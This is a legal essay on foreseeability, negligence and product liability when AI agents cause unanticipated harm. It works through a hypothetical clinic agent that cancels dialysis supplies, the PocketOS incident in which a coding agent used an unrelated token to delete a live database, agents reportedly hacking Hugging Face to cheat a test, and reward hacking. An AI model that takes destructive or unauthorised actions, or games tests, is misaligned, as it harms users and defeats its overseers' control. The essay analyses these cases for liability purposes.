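# Foreseeability and liability when AI agents act in unanticipated ways

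## How negligence and product liability work, and what counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is software that plans and takes a series of actions, using tools, towards a goal someone has set. When an agent injures someone or loses them money, the victim's main claim in American and English law is usually negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts generally limit that liability to foreseeable harm, meaning the kind of harm a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. Agents make this limit harder to apply because people use them to avoid choosing every step themselves, and some of the steps will surprise everyone involved.

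Suppose a small kidney clinic uses an AI agent to order its supplies. The office manager tells it to cut supply costs by 10% before the end of the quarter. That night the agent finds that the clinic can leave its contract for dialysis tubing without penalty until midnight. It cancels the contract and places a cheaper order with a three-week delivery time. Nobody notices until the tubing runs out. A patient misses two dialysis sessions and ends up in intensive care.

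A chatbot would have drafted a cancellation letter for the manager to send. That difference is central to the definition in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The group identified the features that bear on liability: an agent runs from instruction to outcome with little human intervention, breaks a goal into sub-tasks and chooses among them, and changes things in the world through its tools. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, borrows a scale of autonomy from level 0, where the software only processes what it receives, to level 4, where it writes and runs its own code without human prompting. The clinic's agent is at level 3 because a person sets the goal and the software decides how and when to act. Abungu's argument covers only levels 3 and 4. Herbosch (2025),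 in *Liability for AI Agents*, also includes partly supervised systems, arguing that a liability regime must deal with both. The wider definition is more useful because a deployer may be able to switch an approval step on or off quickly.

### The possible defendants

The patient cannot sue the agent because AI has no legal personality in English law, so responsibility for the harm has to fall on a person or a company. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* identifies this as the starting point of the Taskforce's analysis. The Taskforce, a government-supported group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement explains how existing English law applies to AI and creates no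 new rules.

That leaves a fairly long line of people and firms. The table adapts IMDA's list of actors to the clinic.

| Possible defendant | Part in the clinic case | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the language model that does the planning | Training, safety evaluations, guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
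| Tool provider | Made the connector that sends orders and cancellations | The tool's code, access controls, rate limits | When the agent calls the tool, and in what setting |
| System builder | Turned model and tools into a purchasing product | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features | How the clinic uses the product, and the data the clinic supplies |
| Deployer | The clinic | Choice of task, permissions, human checks, monitoring | Flaws in the system's design |
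| User | The office manager | The instruction, and any approval the system asks for | Flaws in the system's design |

One firm can fill several of these roles, and "developer" commonly covers both the company that trains the model and the company that builds the agent. The office manager is an employee, so the clinic would probably be liable for any carelessness by the manager under vicarious liability, which holds an employer liable for an employee's wrong.

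Along this line, the parties closer to the agent's use know more about it but have less control over the model. The model developer can change how the model behaves but has little idea that a kidney clinic is using it, while the clinic knows exactly what the tubing is for but cannot retrain the model. The problem gets worse when the agent delegates. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) cites Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that spreads one task across thousands of sub-agents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything.

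### The elements of negligence

Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* lists five things the patient has to prove in most American states: duty, breach, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. American courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate causation. The patient must prove all five elements against each defendant separately.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a person or class of persons. The judge decides whether it exists. Foreseeability first matters here, because most American courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to someone like the claimant, or harm of this general kind, before they recognise a duty.

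Breach is conduct that falls below reasonable care, and it normally goes to the jury. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law which it calls Restatements. The third Restatement of tort law names three primary factors, which Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, quotes from the draft: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Behind them stands a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless when

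B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. Take some invented figures. A rule that a person must confirm every cancellation costs the clinic $500 a year in staff time. A reasonable clinic would put the yearly chance of a disastrous cancellation at one in a thousand, and the loss at $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000, and the clinic should have had the rule. If a reasonable clinic would have put the chance at one in a million, the expected loss is $2, and leaving the rule out was not careless, however badly things turned out. The word "foreseeable" does this work in the Restatement's version: P and L take the values that a reasonable person would have given them beforehand.

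At this stage the jury looks at the whole range of harm the conduct threatened and ignores what actually happened. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One knocks down a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, though the second driver owes far more in damages.

A factual cause is one without which the harm would not have happened, whether or not the harm was foreseeable. The test applies to the breach, so if the manager would have clicked "yes" on a confirmation request without reading it, the clinic's failure to require confirmation made no difference, and the claim against the clinic on that ground fails.

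Proximate cause is the legal limit on which consequences of a breach the defendant must pay for. English lawyers call much of this "remoteness". Suppose the patient, sent home early because there was no tubing, had been struck by lightning in the car park. The cancellation would be a factual cause, since the patient would otherwise have been indoors. But the risk of lightning is not why it is careless to let an agent cancel medical supplies unchecked. American courts ask about foreseeability again at this stage, but more narrowly, with the jury considering this particular injury to this particular person. The claim may fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

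Injury, the last element, means a loss that the law recognises. The patient's hospital bills and lost wages qualify because they follow from a bodily injury. The courier who lost the work of delivering the tubing has suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. Negligence law sometimes restricts recovery for such loss, and product liability does so consistently, as Herbosch notes. The distinction matters a lot for agents that mostly handle money, data and contracts.

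English law compresses the list. A person is liable who owes a duty of care, falls short of the required standard and thereby causes foreseeable harm, in the summary of the Taskforce's statement in Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

### Palsgraf and the place of foreseeability

American lawyers still argue over where foreseeability belongs in negligence law in terms that come from a case about a railway accident. Two guards on the Long Island Railroad helped a man aboard a moving train and dislodged his small parcel, which was wrapped in newspaper. It held fireworks, which exploded on the rails. The shock knocked down some scales many feet away, and they hit Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for another train. New York's highest court dismissed her claim by four votes to three.

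In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928), writing for the majority, treated the case as one about duty. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," and nothing about the parcel suggested a risk to a woman standing far away. If the guards wronged anyone, they wronged the man with the parcel, so causation never came up. But Cardozo did not require a defendant to foresee the particular way an accident would happen, as long as the possibility of one was clear.

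Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to the world at large to refrain from acts that unreasonably threaten others. In his view, anyone actually harmed by a careless act may sue, including people outside the apparent danger zone. Proximate cause then limits liability, and Andrews wrote of that limit, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He would have courts set it by considering what a prudent person would foresee, the distance in time and space, how directly the act led to the harm, and the number of intervening causes.

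The two judges would probably agree about the claim against the clinic, since anyone running a kidney clinic can foresee what happens to patients when the tubing runs out. They would treat the claim against the model developer differently. Under Cardozo's approach, a judge asks whether a reasonable developer releasing a general-purpose model would have perceived a risk to people like this patient. If not, the claim fails. Under Andrews's approach, carelessness towards anybody is enough to establish a duty. Whether the patient's injury is too remote from the model's training is then a question of proximate cause, which the jury normally decides.

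The Restatement (Third), which the Institute adopted in 2010, largely follows Andrews's view. It moves foreseeability from duty to breach (Steenson, 2023) and replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". According to Zipursky, the drafters worried that judges were deciding jury questions by treating them as questions of duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have followed the Restatement, but Abungu finds that the vast majority of state courts still consider foreseeability when they decide duty. Cardi expected the change to affect results only at the margins, because a judge can still dismiss a claim that no reasonable jury could accept. Agent cases may be an exception, because a ruling that there was no duty can end the claim before the patient sees any of the developer's test results.

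### Product liability, strict liability and contract

Product liability concerns the thing the defendant sold rather than the defendant's conduct. The claimant has to show that the agent counts as a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in it caused the damage while it was unaltered. It is debatable whether software that a firm runs on its own servers for a fee is a product or a service, though Herbosch expects American courts to treat agents as products. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles the question by covering defective AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI.

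Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. Product liability is partly strict, and so is the old English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, under which a landowner is liable when something dangerous that he has brought onto his land escapes. In the original case, water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of the IMDA group thought the rule was a useful analogy for an agent that gets out of control, but others were wary of calling agents dangerous things.

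Firms in the supply chain can use contracts to divide the risk among themselves in advance, and these contracts will often decide who pays in disputes between businesses. HSF Kramer reports that the Taskforce suggested in its draft that cases needing a negligence analysis may be rare. That may be right for disputes between a clinic and its software supplier, but the patient has no contract with the model developer, the tool provider or the system builder. Under the doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it or be bound by it. The builder's terms may make the clinic responsible for everything the agent does, which can settle whether the builder or the clinic pays. Those terms do not end the patient's claim against either, although the IMDA group thought a disclaimer might affect whether a duty existed or how far it went.

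The privity rule once also protected manufacturers from claims by injured people who had no contract with them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), twelve years before *Palsgraf*, Cardozo held that a carmaker could owe a duty to people other than the immediate buyer if their injury was foreseeable. Abungu credits this decision with moving foreseeability to the centre of duty. Where no contract exists, negligence often determines who bears the loss, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* identifies these cases as more difficult.

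### Four meanings of "unanticipated"

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Farrar writes that the agents' creators were surprised, but their surprise has little legal significance. Two months earlier the IMDA paper had listed reward hacking (gaming a test or score instead of doing the task) among the behaviours that a model developer could reasonably disclose to its customers. A defendant who calls an action "unanticipated" may mean any of four things, which lead to different results.

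The exact action was unexpected, but the kind of action was known. Nobody predicted that the clinic's agent would act on a midnight deadline, but the risk that cost-cutting software might cut something people need was already known. The IMDA group discussed a firm whose trading agent loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. The firm may not have foreseen theft, but it would have foreseen financial loss, if only from bad trades. This is the weakest of the four excuses because courts do not usually require anyone to foresee exactly how an accident will happen.

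Suppose the model developer's own tests had shown that the model tends to skip requests for confirmation when a deadline is close, and the developer told no one, including the clinic that deployed the agent. Courts judge foreseeability from each defendant's position, so the same event can be foreseeable to the developer but not to the clinic. A specific warning would change the clinic's position, but a general notice that agents may act unpredictably gives it almost nothing to act on.

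Nobody knew about the purchasing agent's habit, but testing would have revealed it, perhaps in an afternoon with a dummy account and a contract about to lapse. Ignorance is a poor defence here because the Restatement's comments, as Zipursky reports them, treat inadvertent carelessness as negligence and add that reasonable care sometimes requires a person to find out how likely an injury is. The argument will be about how much testing was reasonable, since at some point more testing isn't worth the effort, as Herbosch observes of training.

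If no available method would have revealed the fault, there may be no breach by anyone, and negligence law leaves the loss with the patient. The IMDA group left open who ought to bear that loss. It is disputed how many real failures are of this kind. Abungu argues that opacity and unpredictability come from developers' own design choices, which often favour accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. If so, building the agent differently could have prevented some failures that no test would have caught. Defendants have every reason to argue that the fault was undetectable, and a patient without access to the developer's records will struggle to show that an ordinary test would have caught it.

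## Which aspect of the harm must be foreseeable

Almost any accident becomes unforeseeable if someone describes it in enough detail. The kidney patient's claim may depend on whether the court describes the harm as a midnight cancellation or as cost-cutting software eliminating something a patient needed.

English and American courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but usually not the exact manner in which it came about or its full extent. However, this rule does not settle how broadly to define a "kind" of harm.

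### Kind, manner and extent

The English rule that the kind of harm must be foreseeable comes from a case about an oil spill in Sydney Harbour. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil escape into the water while the ship was taking on fuel. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it also did.

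That would have been enough under an older English rule from the 1921 case *Polemis*. If an act was careless because it was likely to do some damage, the defendant had to pay for all the damage it directly caused. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected the rule in 1961. It treated fire as a different kind of damage from fouling, and the wharf's owners lost their claim for the fire.

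Five years later the same court reached the opposite result on the same fire. The new claimants, who owned ships moored at the wharf, had better evidence, which persuaded the trial judge that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk of fire. The Privy Council held that a slight risk was enough here, since stopping the discharge would have cost nothing. The two decisions show that liability can depend on the available evidence of what experts knew, which is a concern in AI cases because the developer often holds most of that evidence.

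The manner of the harm matters much less. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, gives the example of a Canadian who invented a dangerous way of starting his auto-toboggan, an early snowmobile. His son lost control of it and hit a gas pipe at a school. Gas escaped into the boiler room, a pilot light ignited it, and the explosion and fire damaged the building. Nobody would have predicted that sequence, but a runaway snowmobile will foreseeably damage whatever it hits, and the Manitoba Court of Appeal held the father liable in 1971.

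This is hard to reconcile with the first *Wagon Mound* decision. The Manitoba court treated a dented wall and a gas explosion as one kind of harm, physical damage to a building. The Privy Council could likewise have treated fouling and fire as one kind of harm, physical damage to a wharf, but it refused to.

The extent of the harm does not have to be foreseeable. Under the thin-skull principle, if the kind of harm was foreseeable, the defendant is liable for all of it, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In a 1962 English case, a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip, the burn triggered a cancer, and the employer was liable for his death. The principle applies only after the claimant has shown that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm. As Huberman points out, it therefore does not help a claimant who has trouble finding any careless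 act behind a machine's behaviour.

### Hughes and Doughty

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how the court describes it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin warning lamps around it. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them. Anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned playing with a paraffin lamp, though nobody expected an explosion. The House of Lords described the risk as one of burning, so the boy won.

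In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of extremely hot liquid at a factory. The foreseeable danger was that the liquid would splash somebody, but it didn't. The cover broke down in the heat, and shortly afterwards the liquid erupted and burned an employee standing nearby. Nobody had known that the cover could react in this way. The Court of Appeal described the risk as one of burning by splashing, and the employee lost.

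In both cases, a foreseeable source of burns caused burns through an unforeseen explosion. The employee would have won if the Court of Appeal had described the risk as burning by molten liquid after the cover fell in, and the boy would have lost if the House of Lords had described the risk as burning by touching a broken lamp. Huberman thinks both approaches may be plausible and takes the contrast as a sign that the test is indeterminate.

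A fairly good distinction between the cases is that the paraffin lamp was a known danger that acted more violently than anyone expected, while the eruption came from a property of the cover that nobody knew about. An AI developer will prefer the comparison with the cover, but that comparison gets weaker each time another agent fails in a similar way.

The House of Lords again chose the broader description of the harm in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000). A council had left a rotting boat on land beside a block of flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The council could have foreseen a child falling through the rotten planks, but could hardly have foreseen that boys would try to restore the boat. The Lords held that the relevant risk was that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt, so the boy won. English law therefore tends to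 follow *Hughes*, although a court can still follow *Doughty* where the danger seems different enough.

### The American risk standard

Under section 29 of the Restatement (Third), a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A court applying this "risk standard" first identifies what the defendant should have done differently, then considers which harms that precaution was supposed to prevent and whether the claimant's injury is among them.

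The Restatement illustrates this with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was plainly careless because the child might have shot someone. The broken toe has nothing to do with that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it. If the gun had gone off when it hit the floor and wounded somebody in the next room, he would be liable, however odd the path of the bullet.

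This does not remove all discretion over how to describe the risk. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that the Restatement leaves the matter to the factfinder's "judgment and common sense". But the description now has to be tied to the defendant's conduct, so a claimant who wants a broad description must identify a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken against a risk that broad.

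### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs the bookings, payments and vehicle records of car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers were using, on 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a detailed account given the next day by the company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

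The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do this it needed a token, a string that works like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

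The deletion took nine seconds and a single request, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, while PocketOS worked from a three-month-old copy and tried to rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. The disruption lasted 30 hours (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway eventually recovered the data.

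When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced text stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The text also listed rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without an explicit request. A model's later account is weak evidence of why it acted. The rules are better evidence of foreseeability, because whoever wrote the one against destructive commands must have thought of the danger.

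Suppose a rental firm sued Cursor and Railway in negligence. The court might reject the claim as one for pure economic loss, since it is debatable whether lost data counts as damage to property. Leaving that aside, the parties could describe the harm at four levels.

| Level | Description of the harm | Who would argue for it | Foreseeable in April 2026? | Support in the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
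| 1 | This agent used a web-domain token from an unrelated file to delete this volume | Cursor and Railway | No | Very little, because this is the manner of the harm |
| 2 | A coding agent went beyond its task and destroyed live data | The rental firm, against Cursor | Yes | Good, under *Hughes* and the risk standard |
| 3 | A person or program with access deleted live data by mistake | The rental firm, against Railway | Yes | Good, if Railway should have guarded against mistaken deletion |
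| 4 | Software caused loss | The rental firm, if nothing narrower worked | Always | None, because it corresponds to no particular precaution |

The defendants would do better to rely on *Doughty* than to insist on every detail in the first row. They could argue that everyone knew a coding agent might run a bad command on the system it was working on, but that searching unrelated files for a credential and using it on a different system was a separate danger, as the eruption in *Doughty* was separate from the splash. The argument is respectable, but the risk standard makes it hard for either company to sustain.

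In the Railway case, the obvious precaution was a delay during which the customer could undo a deletion. Railway already offered one on its dashboard. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which predates the incident, explained the 48-hour grace period as protection against accidents such as a misclick or a late-night change. But a request sent directly to Railway's programming interface took effect at once, as Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* acknowledged afterwards. The delay is meant to save live data from mistaken deletion, and it works equally well whether an engineer or an agent makes the mistake. So the third description is the right one for Railway, and the novelty of the agent's behaviour should not matter much.

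Crane also reports that Railway's chief executive responded, "We have evals [tests] for this." The response suggests the company had considered the danger, although the tests may have concerned Railway's own agent.

For Cursor, the missing precaution would be a reliable block on destructive actions that no human had approved. Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, says its guardrails can stop tool calls that might alter or destroy production environments. A company that advertises protection against a danger can't easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The second description fits Cursor best because the precaution concerns what agents do and has little to do with human misclicks.

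PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it, but Crane says that Railway never warned him how powerful it was. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. If PocketOS had no good reason to know that a token for web domains could delete a database, this use of it was less foreseeable to PocketOS than to Railway. But PocketOS could have foreseen the loss of the backups, because according to Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups."

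None of these arguments depends on how much data was deleted. If mistaken deletion was foreseeable, losing three months of bookings rather than three hours' worth affects only the extent of the harm. Railway's recovery of the data reduces the damages but does not change the legal analysis.

Later incidents cannot prove what anyone should have foreseen in April, but they do affect what later defendants should foresee. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A company whose agent destroys a customer's files after that will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as it was when the cement cover fell in *Doughty*.

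### Whether machine learning defeats foreseeability

Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, explains that ordinary software follows instructions a programmer wrote, while machine-learning software adjusts its behaviour according to what has worked before. The developer therefore cannot predict how it will solve the problems it meets after the sale. For this reason, some lawyers once thought that this framework would fail for learning software, and some writers concluded that the software's experiences could count as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the developer of liability. Kowert disagreed, and expected that outside influences would usually reduce a developer's share of the damages rather than eliminate it.

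Huberman developed this worry more thoroughly three years later. If harm comes from something a machine learned for itself, the victim may be unable to hold any human liable, for two reasons. Releasing the machine may not have created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, in which case nobody was careless. Even if somebody was careless, the harm may have come from some other influence on the machine's learning. Returning to the generous rule in *Polemis* would not necessarily help, because that rule also required a careless act and excluded harm from independent causes. But Huberman thought that describing the risk of deploying such machines more broadly might solve the problem.

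The older argument fits today's agents rather badly because it assumes that the machine keeps learning after the developer releases it. The language model inside a coding agent usually does not change between releases, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. Its behaviour is still hard to predict because customers use it in so many different situations, but the developer can reduce this problem by testing more of them, particularly the dangerous ones.

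Lior goes further and argues that existing law can handle even a failure nobody could have specified in advance. She divides AI failures into malfunctions, misuse, and alignment failures, in which the system pursues a different goal from the one its users gave it. She thinks malfunctions and misuse raise few foreseeability problems. Alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, since experts keep warning about them, but any particular one is extremely hard to foresee.

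She would apply foreseeability at a high level of generality. She considers this fair because AI companies sell the technology knowing that the problem is inherent in it. She also thinks deterrence requires it, because if courts demanded foresight of the specific failure, companies could always cite the unsolved alignment problem to avoid paying. Under her approach, a jury need only find that the harm resulted from the general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce.

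*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a case in which a user tells a general-purpose model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this. The paper argues that the developer may still be liable, because the possibility was at least arguably foreseeable. *Hughes* supports this view, since the precise technique the model used to get into the accounts, like the explosion in the manhole, would not need to be foreseeable.

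In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil reaches a similar position for a different reason. He proposes a broad concept of foreseeability for proximate cause in AI cases so that developers bear the cost of the risks they impose on others, and he is willing to change the law to achieve this. Lior believes that judges and juries can already do what she wants under the current rules, so a judge unwilling to make new policy could accept her argument and still reject his.

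Herbosch gives a third supporting argument, that unpredictability is not special to AI. Doctors often can't predict how a treatment will affect a particular patient's recovery, yet courts have long decided malpractice cases. The comparison shows that a defendant can be liable for carelessness even when nobody could have predicted the individual outcome. But it is mainly about proving causation, so it doesn't establish how broadly a court should describe a risk. Abungu also rejects the defence that the specific causal path was novel, and bases a proposal about duty of care on that view.

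Lior is right that the specific failure need not be foreseeable, but "alignment failure" is too broad to be very useful because it covers both an agent that deletes a database and one that sends a rude email. The general risk has to be described specifically enough that a reasonable developer would know what to guard against.

### Objections to a general description

Critics can object that harm can be described so broadly that everything is foreseeable. Lior invites this objection when she cites the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources to make them. She treats it as an example of how catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable, but a company selling purchasing software can't learn from it what to test or change.

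Huberman, drawing on the tort scholar Robert Keeton, explains that negligence and strict liability differ in how broadly they describe the risk. Strict liability describes it so generally that carrying on the activity is enough to make the defendant liable. A court that accepted "software caused loss" as the relevant risk would therefore be imposing something close to strict liability while calling it negligence. People who favor that result should argue for it openly.

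The best reply is that foreseeability is only one part of a negligence claim. The rental firm would still have to show that Railway should have offered an undo period, which depends on the probability of the harm, the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution. If a company could avoid a risk only by no longer selling software, the claim would normally fail because the company had not breached its duty of care.

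Courts can also reject a broad description of the harm. Huberman discusses a 2018 Supreme Court of Canada case in which two teenagers stole a car that a garage had left unlocked. The driver, who had never driven before, crashed, and his passenger suffered a catastrophic brain injury. The passenger argued that theft by minors carries a risk of reckless driving. The court accepted this reasoning but held that the general possibility of theft by minors was not enough. It found too little evidence that minors were likely to steal cars from this garage, so the garage owed him no duty.

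Even supporters of wide liability accept some limits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta releases an open model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's rushed system hurts someone. He considers it implausible to hold Meta liable for the harm. An open release would predictably intensify competition, so Weil evidently does not think every predictable consequence should lead to liability.

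Another concern is that judges will disagree about foreseeability. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and suggest that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. They expect American states to differ on liability for the misuse of AI, as the states have on gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. *Hughes* and *Doughty* support their view, since two appeal courts based in England reached those contrasting decisions within about a year of each other.

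Lior regards the flexibility as an advantage, because it has allowed tort law to adapt to earlier technologies such as the car. But it also lets a judge choose the narrow description, and she admits that it is unclear how courts will treat alignment failures. Weil's more practical solution is for legislatures to settle the liability rules before the cases arrive. He has strict liability and punitive damages in mind, but a statute could equally specify how courts should describe a risk.

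In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence that would give judges a more concrete comparison. If a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of breach. Hacking into a bank account would easily qualify. Deleting a customer's live database without being asked to would probably also qualify, as a violation of those expectations. The proposal deals with breach, so a defendant could still contest proximate cause. But judges would probably agree more often about whether an act resembles theft than about how abstractly to describe it.

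The objection about judges is largely correct for now. Disagreement will matter least where a claim would succeed under several reasonable descriptions, as the claim against Railway probably would. In closer cases, the parties may have to wait for appeal courts to decide. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable claims settle before judgment, which slows this process.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) replies to Lior that courts cannot use general foreseeability to divide fault among several parties. He accepts that it can help show that some duty of care exists. But the mistaken deletion of live data was foreseeable to Railway and Cursor, and arguably to Anthropic, so a court cannot decide from foreseeability alone how much each should pay. Yao would instead use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised.

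Tort law has other ways to divide damages. Under comparative fault, as Kowert explains, a jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the fault. Suppose a rental firm lost $100,000 and the jury put 60% of the fault on Railway and 40% on Cursor. In a state with joint and several liability, the firm could collect the whole sum from Railway, which would then have to recover $40,000 from Cursor. Elsewhere, the firm might have to collect $60,000 from Railway and $40,000 from Cursor. Yao knows about these rules but argues that courts have no principled way to choose the percentages when an agent's actions emerge from many people's decisions.

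The risk standard helps more than Yao acknowledges because it requires the court to consider each defendant's missing precaution separately. The jury can then weigh what each precaution would have cost against how likely it was to prevent the loss. According to Abdelwahab, Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to the programming interface within days. American courts generally do not admit a later repair to prove negligence, but they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

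Yao's objection is strongest when a court has to divide fault between Cursor and Anthropic. Anthropic might have prevented the deletion by training the model differently, and Cursor might have done so by blocking the request. A general description of the risk covers both failures equally well, so the court would need to know what instructions the model received, what it did with them, and which of Cursor's controls should have stopped it.

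## Whether a developer or deployer owes the victim a duty of care

Because a judge decides whether the model developer owed the kidney patient a duty of care, the developer can ask for the claim to be dismissed before it hands over any documents.

A ruling that there was no duty also affects people outside the case. In *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007), the Arizona Supreme Court treated a finding of no duty as a rule that certain kinds of defendant are never liable for harm they carelessly cause, "no matter how unreasonable their conduct." A decision that model developers owe no duty of care to their customers' patients would therefore protect even reckless developers.

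Judges have more discretion over duty than over breach, where they must defer to any view a reasonable jury could take. Cardi argues that duty has therefore become the main way judges weed out claims they think unworthy. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson 2023) describes a Texas case in which the trial judge heard two days of evidence, including competing experts, just to decide whether the defendant owed a duty to the victim of a robbery at an apartment complex. The Texas Supreme Court agreed in 2017 that the victim's claim failed, but Justice Willett worried that judges in such cases weigh much the same things a jury weighs in deciding whether someone was careless.

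In England a judge decides an ordinary negligence claim without a jury, though a defendant can still ask the court to strike it out early. Foreseeable harm is necessary for a duty of care but not sufficient. When someone's act physically injures another person, a settled category of duty usually applies. The best known comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty to the consumer of its product. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the Supreme Court told judges to develop such categories cautiously, by analogy. A model developer closely resembles a manufacturer, but Mrs Donoghue's ginger beer reached her in a sealed, opaque bottle, whereas the model reached the kidney patient through a system builder and a clinic, both of which could have tested it.

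### Foreseeability in the state courts

In *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (2011), Cardi surveyed how courts in every American jurisdiction decide duty. Abungu reports that the courts that consider foreseeability often call it the most important factor, but differ on what must be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers look at the harm, harm to this claimant, or the risk, or don't specify. Most examine the claimant's own injury in detail. Others say they consider only whether the conduct created a class of risk that includes the injury, but they tend to consider the details anyway when deciding whether the injury belongs to that class. A handful consistently avoid the details. Abungu finds that little has changed since the survey.

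The table draws on decisions that Steenson collects, and its last column applies each state's rule to the clinic.

| State | Role of foreseeability in duty | The patient's claim against the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None since 2007 | Needs a recognised relationship or a source of public policy, usually a statute |
| Wisconsin | None, because everyone owes care to the world at large | Probably survives, and the argument moves to breach |
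| New Mexico | None, and a judge who finds no duty must give specific policy reasons | Probably survives unless the developer has a good policy argument |
| Indiana | The judge considers the broad type of claimant and the broad type of harm | Depends on how the judge describes the harm |
| Minnesota | The specific danger must have been reasonable to expect, but the jury decides close cases | Has a fair chance of reaching a jury |

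In *Gipson*, a restaurant worker named Kasey gave eight prescription painkillers to a colleague's girlfriend at a staff party. The colleague took them from her, drank heavily and died in his sleep. The court held that Kasey owed him a duty of care based on Arizona's statutes against passing on prescription drugs. It refused to consider foreseeability in deciding duty because foreseeability depends on the facts of each case, which are for the jury, and because discussing it can obscure a judge's real reasons.

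New Mexico's Supreme Court went further in 2014, in a case about a truck that crashed through the front of a medical clinic in a shopping centre. The trial judge had called the accident unforeseeable and found no duty. The Supreme Court reversed, and told judges in this position to imagine how twelve adults from very different backgrounds might view the evidence.

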